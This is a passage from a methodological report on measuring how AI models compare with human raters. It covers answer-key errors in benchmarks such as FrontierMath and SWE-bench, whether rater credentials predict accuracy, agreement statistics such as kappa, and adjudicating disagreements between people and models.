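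GPT-5.5 goes from 1.2 points behind to 10.4 points ahead, though its answers stay the same. Part of its gain in the second step came from the selection method, because a label could change only if GPT-5.5 had mostly disagreed with it. But Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the selection, gained 3.3 points in that step, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5, so bias towards GPT-5.5 in particular can't explain much of the gain. The review would still have missed any mistake that all the leading models shared.

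Some of these items may have no right answer. All three lexicographers chose the same sense on only 35.5% of the 363 items, or 63.1% after the researchers merged closely related senses. When experts disagree on an item, matching the key may show only that someone shares the key writer's habits.

### Mathematics and code

FrontierMath's answer key was checked more carefully than most. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and that a second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, with a full human review still to come. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June update corrected 135 problems and removed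 12, a total of 42% of the original 350.

Selection doesn't explain the jump from 5% to 42%, because the early estimate came from a random sample and the later review covered the whole benchmark. The benchmark changed between the two reviews, and they may have counted different things as errors. If both had applied the same standard to the same problems, the first reviewers would have found only about one in eight of the errors. Random sampling protects against picking unusual items, but reviewers can still overlook the kinds of errors they tend to miss.

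Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected problems, while their ranking stayed similar. The similar ranking is reassuring for comparisons between models, but it doesn't help in comparing models with people. If every model gains ten points and the human score still comes from the old key, every competence gap changes by ten points.

The program that compares answers with the key can also be faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a grading fault in January 2026 that had denied GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 credit for a problem they had solved. This lowered each score by about two percentage points on a private set of 48 problems.

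In the SWE-bench audits, the headline number depends most on which tasks were chosen. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's second review of 138 of those 500, the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team verified any issue they raised. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to have serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

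The 59.4% rate applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason models fail. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The tests for those tasks accept some solutions, but they might also accept wrong ones, which an audit of failures cannot detect. Before this audit, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the whole set.

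Some of these faults helped models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description does not ask for, and the model's written reasoning refers to the software version that introduced the parameter. A programmer who worked only from the description would probably have failed. In this case, g is negative and the measured gap is too large.

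OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, counted 249. The engineers were more likely to object that tests were too lenient and let an incomplete fix pass. They named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

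The audits are easier to compare when each count of faults is also a share of the whole set.

| Key | Items that people rechecked | Faulty among those | Known faults as a share of the set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual consistency, four datasets | Those that models disputed in a random 640 | under half | 13% of the sample |
| Word senses | 363 that GPT-5.5 mostly disputed | 74% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 59% | 16% |
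| SWE-bench Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | 87% | 34% |

The word-sense row includes the dropped items, and the last row uses the engineers' count. The third column mostly reflects how well the selection worked. The fourth column is closer to a lower bound on the true error rate, since it treats every item that people did not recheck as correct.

### What the remedies cost and what they leave

Automatic checks are the cheapest remedy. Nahum and colleagues estimate that a model's label costs 100 to 1,000 times less than a person's. Philippov and colleagues paid $866 to have GPT-5.5 relabel 226,036 items of a training corpus, which is under half a cent each. Experts then need to read only the items where the model disagrees with the key. This method misses every error that the checking model makes too, and it biases the corrections towards the answers of similar models. That is a problem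 when measuring a competence gap, because models are one of the two groups being compared. An investigator could offset some of the bias by also sending the experts every item on which a majority of human raters dispute the key. Simpler scripts catch fewer errors. For example, a program that compares a submission with the stored answer to a mathematics problem can't detect that the stored answer is wrong.

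In independent double-keying, two people label every item without seeing each other's work, and a third settles the differences. This at least doubles the cost of the key. If there are two possible labels and each keyer errs independently on 10% of items, both are wrong on only 1%, and they differ on 18%, which go to the third person. But if each keyer's 10% includes the same 4% of items because both hold the same misconception, at least 4% of the key stays wrong, and a third keyer with the same background won't change that. SWE-bench Verified had three independent reviewers per task from the start.

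Blind re-review of a random sample costs less, because the experts see only a few hundred items. They must not know the key's label or either party's answer. If they find 20 errors in 200 items, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 14%. The errors outside the sample remain in the key, but the investigator can correct the gap for them. Suppose that, of the 20 wrongly labelled items, only the model was right on 14 and only the rater on 2. Then eg is (14 − 2)/200, or 6 points, and the measured gap is about 12 points too low, with a standard error of about 4. The correction is reliable only to the extent that the reviewers are better than the people who made the key, and the 1-in-20 estimate for FrontierMath suggests how unreliable expert review can be.

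Random review also works well with automatic flagging. Experts read everything the models flag, plus a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, they can't tell how many broken tasks the models missed. If OpenAI's engineers had reviewed a random 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro and found 5 broken, the estimated share of broken tasks in the whole benchmark would have risen by about 3 percentage points.

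Reporting an answer key's error rate takes almost no effort once someone has measured it, but it is still not routine, and it doesn't correct any labels. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that the documentation that conferences request describes how a dataset was created but doesn't measure its quality. A published error rate may also be too low, as Epoch AI's figure of 5–10% for SWE-bench Verified turned out to be.

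Even so, the key's error rate limits how far a measured gap can be off. Since g can't exceed 100 points in either direction, errors in a key with two labels can't move the gap by more than 2e. A measured gap larger than 2e therefore has the right sign, regardless of who shares the key's mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the AI rater led the human majority vote by 7.1 points, so errors on less than about 3.5% of sentences could not have reversed the result. If the key had more errors, the direction of the bias is hard to guess. The human raters may have made the same mistakes as the trained fact-checkers, which would make the AI's true lead larger. But the AI had learned from fact-checks by skilled people, so it may have made those mistakes too.

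## Credentials as a stand-in for competence

Credentials used in place of tested skill include degrees, years of experience, professional licences, a higher pay tier and membership in a data vendor's "expert" pool. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), for example, describes its annotators as copy-editors and writers with 15 to 30 years of experience.

In a screening test, unlike a credential check, candidates are scored on a sample of the work itself. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) used both to hire people to mark passages in model-written text. The researchers first limited the job on Prolific to native English speakers with more than 100 past submissions and an approval rate above 99%. Of the 230 people who then took a scored qualification task, only 50 did well enough to be invited. The pass rate depends on the passing score the researchers chose, but a near-perfect approval rate on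 the platform was evidently a poor guide to skill at this task.

### What gets disclosed

Credentials are popular because raters can report their education on a form in a minute, whereas a test of how well they judge needs an answer key. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) states the usual assumption that good feedback requires labellers with "a qualified level of education" and excellent English.

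Papers also tend to report annotators' credentials. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract descriptions of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers gave the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks but mentioned training for only 18.7%. Papers in which people evaluated model outputs gave less detail than papers that built datasets and more often left out quality control.

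OpenAI's early RLHF papers gave unusually detailed information about their raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 17 had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI also screened candidates by having them rank model outputs and flag sensitive text, and looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers. This tested candidates on the work itself, but it measured agreement with the researchers, not accuracy. A candidate who noticed an error that the researchers had missed would have scored lower for it. OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled the training data, so a rater who spotted a false claim could have followed the instructions and still preferred the output that contained it.

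*WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that answers questions by searching the web. Its contractors usually had an undergraduate degree or higher, passed a paid trial that researchers checked by hand, and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the researchers 74% of the time. But OpenAI asked them only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, and did not require them to research whether it was true. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, so the contractors' usual education level is weak evidence of how educated the person behind a given label was.

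*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish, found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 or the work that followed it.

### From a degree to an accurate judgement

Someone who infers accuracy from a credential relies on three premises:

- People with the credential have more skill in the field than people without it.
- People with more skill in the field judge these particular items more accurately.
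- The rater worked within the field and had enough time to use the skill.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) scored people with and without a credential against the same answer key. Each participant read 48 Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant several people, nobody in particular (as in "anyone who forgets their key") or one specific person.

| Group | People | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
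| Prolific workers who listed "English language" as an area of expertise | 41 | 68.5% |
| Prolific workers who did not | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-declared experts did no better than the others. Hartmann suspects that Prolific's category was too vague to pick out people who had studied linguistics, in which case the credential did not indicate skill in linguistics at all. The seven linguistics students did about 12 points better, although almost none of them spoke English as a first language. With so few students, this difference could still be due to chance. Hartmann also wrote the answer key using his own classification of pronouns, and local linguistics students may have learned to think about pronouns in a similar way.

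Both the self-declared experts and the students could appear in a paper as "annotators with expertise in English". Kimi K3, the best model in the study, scored 94.5%, so its competence gap is +26.0 points against one group and +13.7 against the other.

The best Prolific worker scored 89.6%, about 21 points above the average, while the difference between groups was half a point. Much of that worker's lead could be luck, because a score on 48 items has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and chance alone would put the best of 66 equally able people about 16 points above average. The excluded MMLU participant, who far outscored four others from the same recruitment, is better evidence that people with similar descriptions can differ greatly.

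Even a genuine and relevant credential may add little on particular items. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) compared contractors with experts professionally trained in language assessment. The experts were only barely more accurate at scoring essays, though the researchers had expected them to do much better, and the contractors were slightly ahead on reading comprehension. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers coded political texts, and neither education nor political knowledge robustly predicted how well a worker's codes matched other human coding. The sample was modest, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

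Other results favour credentials. In *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), people who worked in data visualisation or analysis rated charts a little more consistently than other people (average within-group error of 0.42, against 0.49). Consistent raters can all be wrong in the same way, but the researchers also found that relevant experience and higher education were associated with somewhat closer alignment to expert standards. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) ranks expert labels above those of students, crowdworkers and a language model. But all the expert labels came from one person, so the value of expertise can't be separated from that person's ability. None of these studies scored raters on the pairs of chatbot answers that RLHF workers compare.

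Readers can seldom check whether raters stayed within their field. *ReviewScore* (2025), in which annotators looked for misinformed points in peer reviews of AI papers, is an exception. The papers' average relevance to the annotators' expertise was 4.06 out of 5, and no annotator had a score below 3. The researchers also report an average of 3.93 publications per annotator, and conclude that the annotators were highly experienced. The relevance scores are good evidence that the annotators worked on familiar subjects, but the publication count is much weaker evidence that they can tell a misinformed review from a sound one.

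The relevant field isn't always the obvious one, either. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports that its two medical datasets required no medical expertise, because written guidelines defined which text patterns to label. All the annotators had a bachelor's degree and at least two years of annotation experience, and had passed a pilot phase. Yet on one of the six datasets, at least four annotators chose the same label for only 44.8% of items, so people with the same credentials often gave different answers. Raters with good credentials can also do poor work when they have too little time.

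### Checking a credential against a key

An investigator can validate a credential by giving people with and without it the same items with an answer key, under raters' normal working conditions. Comparing average scores is not enough, because two groups can have different averages and still overlap almost completely.

In an invented test, 50 people with chemistry degrees judge answers with an average accuracy of 75%, and 50 people without degrees average 70%. Within each group, individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, and everyone judges enough items for luck to matter little. The difference of 5 points has a standard error of 2, so it is probably real. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives d = 0.5. If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, then

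chance that a random degree-holder beats a random non-holder = Φ(d / √2) = 64%

share of individual variation that the degree predicts = d² / (d² + 4) = 6%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two curves overlap by about 80%. A developer who hires hundreds of degree-holders gets a pool that is 5 points better on average, which may be worth the higher pay. But the degree is little help in deciding which of two particular raters to believe.

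A short screening test could do as well. If the developer tested the people without degrees on 50 items with known answers and kept the better-scoring half, that half's true average would be about 77%, after allowing for luck on so short a test, compared with 70% for the whole group. The developer would have to measure the improvement on new items. Hartmann also selected participants by performance, which raised the average of the students and self-declared experts from about 70% to 78.5%. Part of that rise is luck, because he calculated both figures from the same items.

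### Estimating reliability from the labels

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, ignore annotators' backgrounds altogether and infer each person's reliability from the labels. They train a language model on labels from several people and give each person i a number β_i between 0 and 1, which they adjust together with the model during training. If an item has K possible labels, the assumed chance that person i gives it label y is

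P(label = y) = β_i × P_model(y) + (1 − β_i) / K

where P_model(y) is the probability that the model itself assigns to y. A person with β = 1 answers as the model predicts, and one with β = 0 guesses. When someone keeps choosing labels that the model considers unlikely, a low β fits her labels best, and a low β in turn reduces her influence on the model.

To check the estimates, Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated annotators whose accuracy they had set themselves. A guesser is right on one item in K, so β has to be converted into an accuracy of β + (1 − β)/K before the two are comparable. These are the results for one set of four-option questions:

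| True accuracy | Learned β | Accuracy that β implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.82 | 86.5% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 49.8% |
| 10% | 0.02 | 26.5% |

The estimates are close for the two better annotators. The worst annotator scored below chance, which the formula can't represent. On a set of two-option questions, the estimate also failed for the best annotator, who was right 90% of the time but received a β of 0.30, which implies 65% accuracy. This is a serious weakness for RLHF, where raters usually choose between two outputs. The ranking of annotators was still correct, and Ghiasvand and colleagues recommend using β to decide how much to trust an annotator, not to measure accuracy.

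The method raised a small model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% using real crowd labels for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, with one label per comment. However, the researchers had built the training pool from the 150 workers who agreed with the answer key most and the 150 who agreed least, which made unreliable workers easier to identify than usual. The method made almost no difference on labels from trained raters of similar quality. It can also fail when most annotators share a misconception, because the model learns the misconception and the annotators who are right appear unreliable.

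Information about annotators' backgrounds can still improve this kind of estimate. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses it to sort annotators into groups that may hold different views, for instance on what is offensive, so that a minority's considered opinion does not count as carelessness. In simulations, its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that does not use groups. Competence here means how often an annotator gives their group's sincere answer instead of an arbitrary one, which is closer to diligence than to knowledge.

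### When experts also supply the truth

When there is no answer key, expertise may be the best evidence available. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) concludes that legal texts often require domain experts, who apply specialised concepts consistently and resolve ambiguities that other people misread. It also concludes that pooled labels from non-experts can be very reliable on general tasks such as judging sentiment. The weak results for credentials above come mostly from tasks that any educated person can attempt. On medical scans or contract law, people without training might do little better than guess, and a credential could predict a large difference in accuracy. Experts are also often the only people who can write the answer key, so checking whether a credential predicts accuracy usually means trusting some other credential.

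Using credentials as a stand-in for competence becomes circular when the same credential determines both who the raters are and whose labels count as correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) scores models against labels from "highly selective, qualified experts". This measures how well a model reproduces expert labels, but it can't show that a model is better than the experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes a procedure for researchers who have only one expert, which scores the model and the non-experts on how well they match her. The procedure can help a researcher choose between a model and non-experts, but it can't measure the gap between the model and the expert because it treats her labels as correct.

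Suppose an expert is right on 90% of true-or-false items and a model on 98%, and their errors are independent. If the expert's labels serve as the answer key, she scores 100% and the model scores 88.4%, so a true gap of +8 points appears as −11.6. A second, equally good expert whose errors are also independent would score only 82% against the same key. The model scores 6.4 points higher than she does, so this gap has the right sign. If the two experts shared mistakes, the gap could turn negative again, as it could with any answer key whose mistakes the second expert shared.

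*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) takes a similar approach with three experts, who each made 1,050 ratings of conversations. The researchers compared the experts' agreement with one another to models' and crowdworkers' agreement with the experts' median rating. They did not treat the experts' ratings as the truth, because the experts sometimes disagreed for good reasons.

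## Agreement between raters and models

An investigator without an answer key can still give a rater and a model the same items and count how often their labels match. This raw agreement limits how much their accuracy can differ, but it doesn't show which is more accurate. If someone better informed then grades the items they labeled differently, the competence gap is the difference between the number of those items each got right, divided by the total number of items.

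### Raw agreement and kappa

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a complete set of counts from a comparison in which a person and a model judge labelled the same 100 texts. Other models had written the texts while answering medical questions accompanied by misleading material. Each label recorded whether the text mentioned the misleading cue. The person did not see the judge's verdicts.

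| | Judge: silent | Judge: mentioned | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person: silent | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| Person: mentioned | 0 | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The labels match on 35 + 62 = 97 texts, so raw agreement is 97%. Some of these matches would occur even if both had handed out labels at random, each at their own usual rate. The expected share of such matches is 0.38 × 0.35 + 0.62 × 0.65 = 0.536. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two parties covered:

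kappa = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.97 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.94

Correcting for chance makes the most difference when one label dominates. In *TenetBench* (2026), which tests language models against professional codes of ethics, one label made up 98.2% of the ratings on one scale. Kappa fell to 0.000, although even the pair of annotators who agreed least gave the same label 94.9% of the time. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one party gives every item the same label, because expected and actual agreement are then equal. A kappa of zero may therefore reflect only how rarely the other label came up, and 95% raw agreement may only show that both parties usually pick the common label. The full table of counts is more useful than either number.

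### Why the match rate can't show who is better

Let r be the rater's accuracy and m the model's. If there are two possible labels and the errors are independent, the parties match when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = rm + (1 − r)(1 − m)

If one party is 80% accurate and the other 90%, their agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%, whether the rater or the model is more accurate. Accuracies of 98% and 75%, or 84.6% for both, also give 74%. An investigator who knows only the agreement rate therefore can't rule out that the model is 23 points more accurate than the rater, 23 points less accurate, or equally accurate. Patterns of agreement between two judges can't yield estimates of accuracy, but patterns among three or more can, given an assumption about how their errors coincide.

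Errors are rarely independent, because people and models tend to find the same items hard. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item. A model judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.755 on items where the most popular label had only a plurality, 0.80 where it had a majority and 0.93 where all five people agreed. Shared difficulty raises agreement without making anyone more accurate. If the 80% rater gets 95% of an easy half right and 65% of a hard half, while the 90% model gets 99% and 81%, they agree on about 77% of items, compared with 74% if their errors were independent.

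Agreement can fall as a model improves. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves this for two-label tasks in which the models under test are right wherever the judge is right, and also on some other items. Suppose a rater is right on 80 of 100 items. One model is right on the same 80 and on 5 of her mistakes, so it agrees with her on 95 items. A better model is right on the same 80 and on 15 of her mistakes, so it agrees with her on only 85, and ranking the two models by agreement would put the worse one first.

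### The disagreement bound

When a rater and a model give an item the same label, both are right or both are wrong, so the item adds the same amount to both accuracies. Only items they label differently can make their accuracies differ, and each of these changes the difference in correct answers by at most one. The competence gap, in either direction, therefore can't exceed the disagreement rate. This holds for any number of labels and any pattern of shared mistakes.

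The person and the judge who labelled medical texts disagreed on 3 of 100, so their accuracies on those texts differ by at most 3 points, whatever the true labels are. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate on similar texts reaches about 8.5%, but that still rules out a very large gap. At the 74% agreement in the earlier example, the accuracies could differ by up to 26 points, a limit that rules out few gaps of practical interest.

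Disagreement also limits the two parties' average accuracy. When they give different labels, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on a fraction d of items, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2. For example, two people who agree on 60% of items can't average more than 80% accuracy.

If we treat the human labels as correct, every disagreement counts as a model error, so the model's accuracy is lower than the raters' by the full disagreement rate. This is the largest gap in the raters' favour that the data allow.

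### Grading only the disagreements

Suppose the rater and the model differ on a share d of the items. Among those, the model is right on a share p and the rater on a share q. Let a be the share of all items on which both are right. The model's accuracy is a + dp and the rater's is a + dq, so

gap = (a + dp) − (a + dq) = d(p − q)

The unknown a cancels, so nobody needs to grade the items on which the parties agree. With two labels, exactly one party is right on each disputed item, so q = 1 − p and the gap is d(2p − 1). With three or more labels, both parties can be wrong, so p and q may add up to less than 1.

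In a hypothetical test, a rater and a model each assign one of two labels to 1,000 items and disagree on 200. An adjudicator finds the model right on 140 of these and the rater right on 60, so the model's accuracy is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 8 percentage points higher. If all 800 matching labels are correct, the model's accuracy is 94% and the rater's is 86%. If 300 of the 800 are wrong, the accuracies are 64% and 56%. The gap is the same in both cases, but a developer would regard them very differently, and couldn't tell which case applied from the adjudicated disagreements alone.

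The method saves a lot of expert time. If the adjudicator grades a random sample of k disputed items, and the parties have labelled so many items that d is known precisely, then

standard error of the gap = d × √((p + q − (p − q)²) / k)

With the proportions above and k = 100, the standard error is 1.8 points. Grading 100 items drawn from the whole set would give a standard error of 4.4 points, because the parties would agree on about 80 of them. An investigator would have to grade about 580 items from the whole set to match the precision of 100 disputed ones.

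The adjudicator is the weak point. When there are two possible labels and the adjudicator's mistakes are unrelated to either party, they multiply the measured gap by 1 − 2e, just as errors in an answer key do. Here, though, e is the error rate on disputed items, which are probably harder than average. If the adjudicator is wrong on a fifth of them, a true gap of 8 points is measured as 4.8.

### Three adjudicated comparisons

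The audit of factual-consistency labels by Nahum and colleagues provides the necessary counts for four sets of 160 two-label items. Two of the researchers blindly resolved every disagreement between the original labels and the models' combined verdict.

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with crowd workers on 200 sentences about the minimum wage, each labelled as an argument for, an argument against, or no argument. Seven crowd workers had labelled each sentence, so the comparison is with a pool of raters rather than a single one. GPT-4o differed from the human label on 31 sentences and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, on 35. Some sentences were disputed by both models, leaving 46 distinct sentences. All of these were reviewed, apparently by the researchers themselves, who don't mention any blinding. GPT-4o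 was right in 13 of its 31 disputes, the crowd workers in 17, and neither in 1. In o3-mini's 35 disputes, the model was right in 10, the crowd workers in 21, and neither in 4.

*Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* compares human reviewers with GPT-5-mini on 1,007 ratings of a study's risk of bias. One expert re-judged the 85 ratings on which the reviewers and the model pointed in opposite directions. The expert read both sides' justifications and so was not blind. The expert sided with the human 40 times and with the model 26 times, and chose a rating between the two 19 times.

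| Items | Disagreement (d) | Model right (p) | Human label right (q) | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency of summaries | 39.4% | 43% | 57% | −5.6 |
| Consistency of dialogue | 34.4% | 62% | 38% | +8.1 |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 46% | 54% | −1.3 |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 28% | 72% | −10.0 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-4o | 15.5% | 42% | 55% | −2.0 |
| Minimum wage, o3-mini | 17.5% | 29% | 60% | −5.5 |
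| Risk of bias, GPT-5-mini | 8.4% | 31% | 47% | −1.4 |

The gaps can be calculated from the identity and the published counts. The models agreed with the original labels more often on paraphrases (77.5%) than on dialogue (65.6%), yet they were 10 points behind the human raters on paraphrases and 8 points ahead on dialogue, so agreement would have been misleading about where the models were competent.

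The samples are too small to distinguish most of these gaps from zero. The standard errors are 3 to 5 points in the first four rows, just under 3 for the minimum wage and 0.8 for risk of bias. Only the deficit on paraphrases is clearly different from zero, and the o3-mini deficit is borderline. Newer models have also overtaken all of those in the table.

Scoring GPT-4o against the human labels, as is usual, would have put it 15.5 points behind the crowd workers on the minimum-wage sentences instead of 2. Pietroń and colleagues note that counting the disputes decided in GPT-4o's favor would raise its accuracy from 84.5% to 91%. They warn against relying on this figure because nobody checked the sentences on which GPT-4o and the crowd workers agreed. The other model's labels provide a partial check, since they differ from the shared label on 15 of those sentences. Any of the 15 that the crowd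 workers got wrong, GPT-4o also got wrong, and each such error would lower GPT-4o's accuracy below 91% but leave the gap at −2.0.

The adjudicator has to grade either all the disputes or a random sample. Across the four consistency datasets, the models were right in 46% of disputes. When the models' confidence in their verdict exceeded 95%, however, Nahum and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Sending only these confident cases to an expert is a good way to find errors in a dataset, but putting the resulting p into the formula would wrongly show the models ahead of the raters.

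### Choosing the adjudicator

An adjudicator can settle a dispute only if she is more reliable on it than both parties. When the model is already better than the available experts, such a person may be hard to find, so researchers sometimes use a stronger model instead. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to re-grade 40 proofs on which cheaper model judges and human graders had disagreed about a pass, without showing it either side's grade. Its grades matched the cheaper judges' about 45% of the time. If GPT-5.5's grades are correct, the cheaper judges are less accurate than the human graders by about a tenth of the disagreement rate.

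That reading assumes GPT-5.5's mistakes favour neither side. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the cheaper models, p is too high and the human graders' true lead is larger. The study concludes only that most of the disputes aren't clear-cut errors by the judges. Some were about whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which is a question about the marking standard as much as about mathematics.

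The study also shows that coarse labels can hide disagreement. When the cheaper judges had passed a proof but GPT-5.5 and the human both failed it, their pass-or-fail labels matched even though GPT-5.5's score differed from the human's by 2.9 points on average.

In *TenetBench*, three annotators rated each element and one adjudicator resolved what they left unsettled, including a quarter of the ratings for norm violations. Any quirk in how the adjudicator interprets the rules is then treated as correct in the results.

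### Human agreement as a ceiling

Many studies measure how often two people agree and treat that rate as the highest a model could reach. This comparison makes sense when no single label is correct, as with the conversation ratings in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*.

When items have a true answer, a model can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. If two raters are each right on 85% of items with two possible labels, and their errors are independent, they agree with each other on 74.5% of items, while a perfect model agrees with each of them on 85%. A model that exceeds the human agreement rate may therefore be more accurate than the raters.

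Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, report such a case. They classified how chatbots respond when a user disputes an answer, giving each response four labels, one of which recorded whether the chatbot kept its original claim. A Llama 3.3 70B judge gave the same label as an expert 82.2% of the time on 320 responses (kappa 0.67). A second expert, who labelled 100 of these responses without seeing the first expert's labels, matched the first 77.5% of the time (kappa 0.58). Since nobody adjudicated the differences, the judge may be better than the second expert, but the results are equally compatible with it sharing the first expert's reading of the rules.

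A model can also match the rate at which experts agree with each other without being interchangeable with a person. The judge and two experts each used four labels to classify what happened to the original claim. The judge agreed with the first expert on 70.9% of responses, and the second expert agreed with the first on 69.0%. Alnasser and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the fine distinctions were hard for everyone. But when both experts chose the same label, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time, which suggests that it also had difficulties of its own. Merging the four labels into two, "kept" and "dropped", raised this figure to 85.2%.

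The opposite error arises when raters share mistakes. Suppose two raters hold the same misconception, which makes both wrong on the same 15% of two-label items. On the rest, each is right 95% of the time, independently. Each rater's accuracy is about 81%, but they agree on 92% of items because their shared mistakes count as agreement. A perfect model agrees with each rater on only 81% of items, so it would look 11 points less reliable than the raters despite being 19 points more accurate. A second model that had learned the misconception but made no other mistakes would agree with each rater on about 96% of items, so it would look better than both the raters and the perfect model.

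An adjudicator who sees only the items on which the raters differ can't correct these mistakes, as with double-keyed answer keys. For *Beyond Human Gold Standards*, two health-care professionals classified research abstracts and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers still improved the labels by re-examining the abstracts on which at least four language models contradicted the result. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* also found errors that remained after double extraction by trained evaluators and expert adjudication. About a third of its audited labels for data sharing needed correction, mostly because people had understood the definition differently.

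### When models agree with each other

Agreement between models is even cheaper to measure, and a pilot study in astronomy shows how much it can differ from agreement with people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) took research questions based on papers published before a cutoff date and asked whether later papers had answered them. The possible labels were "answered", "partially addressed", "posed but still open" and "not addressed". Seven raters labelled the same 90 items: five models, a commissioned professional annotation team, and Mao, who is not an expert in the field and did not know which system had produced each question or how the models had labelled it.

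| Pair | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Professional team and the author | 0.17 |
| Professional team and each model | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| The author and each model | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 |

The two newest models, from different companies, gave the same label to 67 of the 90 items. A researcher who had validated one against the other would have reported a kappa about three times as high as that between the two human parties. GPT-4.1, however, agreed slightly better with the professional team than with GPT-4 Turbo. The highest figure in the table, between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, is partly an artifact, because both models almost never used the label "answered" and so were mostly choosing between two labels instead of four.

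None of this shows whether the people or the models were more accurate. The two human parties agreed on at most 44% of items, so their average accuracy was at most 72%. The same bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is 87%. The models could therefore have been more accurate, or they could have shared a misreading that neither human party had. Mao blames the categories more than the judges, because careful readers could not apply them consistently. In support of this, when Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept the definitions, GPT-4.1's agreement with its own earlier labels fell to a kappa of 0.57, compared with at least 0.91 when it repeated the task unchanged. Some of the models' agreement may come from shared associations with words such as "answered".

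Another check in the study measured errors. Mao paired each of the 90 questions with papers retrieved for a different question, so the correct label should have been "not addressed". GPT-4.1 labeled the papers as addressing the question in 18 cases (20%). The human raters did not take this test, so it can't measure the competence gap between them and the model.

### How much a weaker judge's labels are worth

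Dorner and colleagues show that a cheaper, less accurate judge cannot replace most of the experts who supply true labels, even if its agreement rate is high, when it is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at the task. Their mathematics covers both model and human judges, so it applies to raters less skilled than the model they assess.

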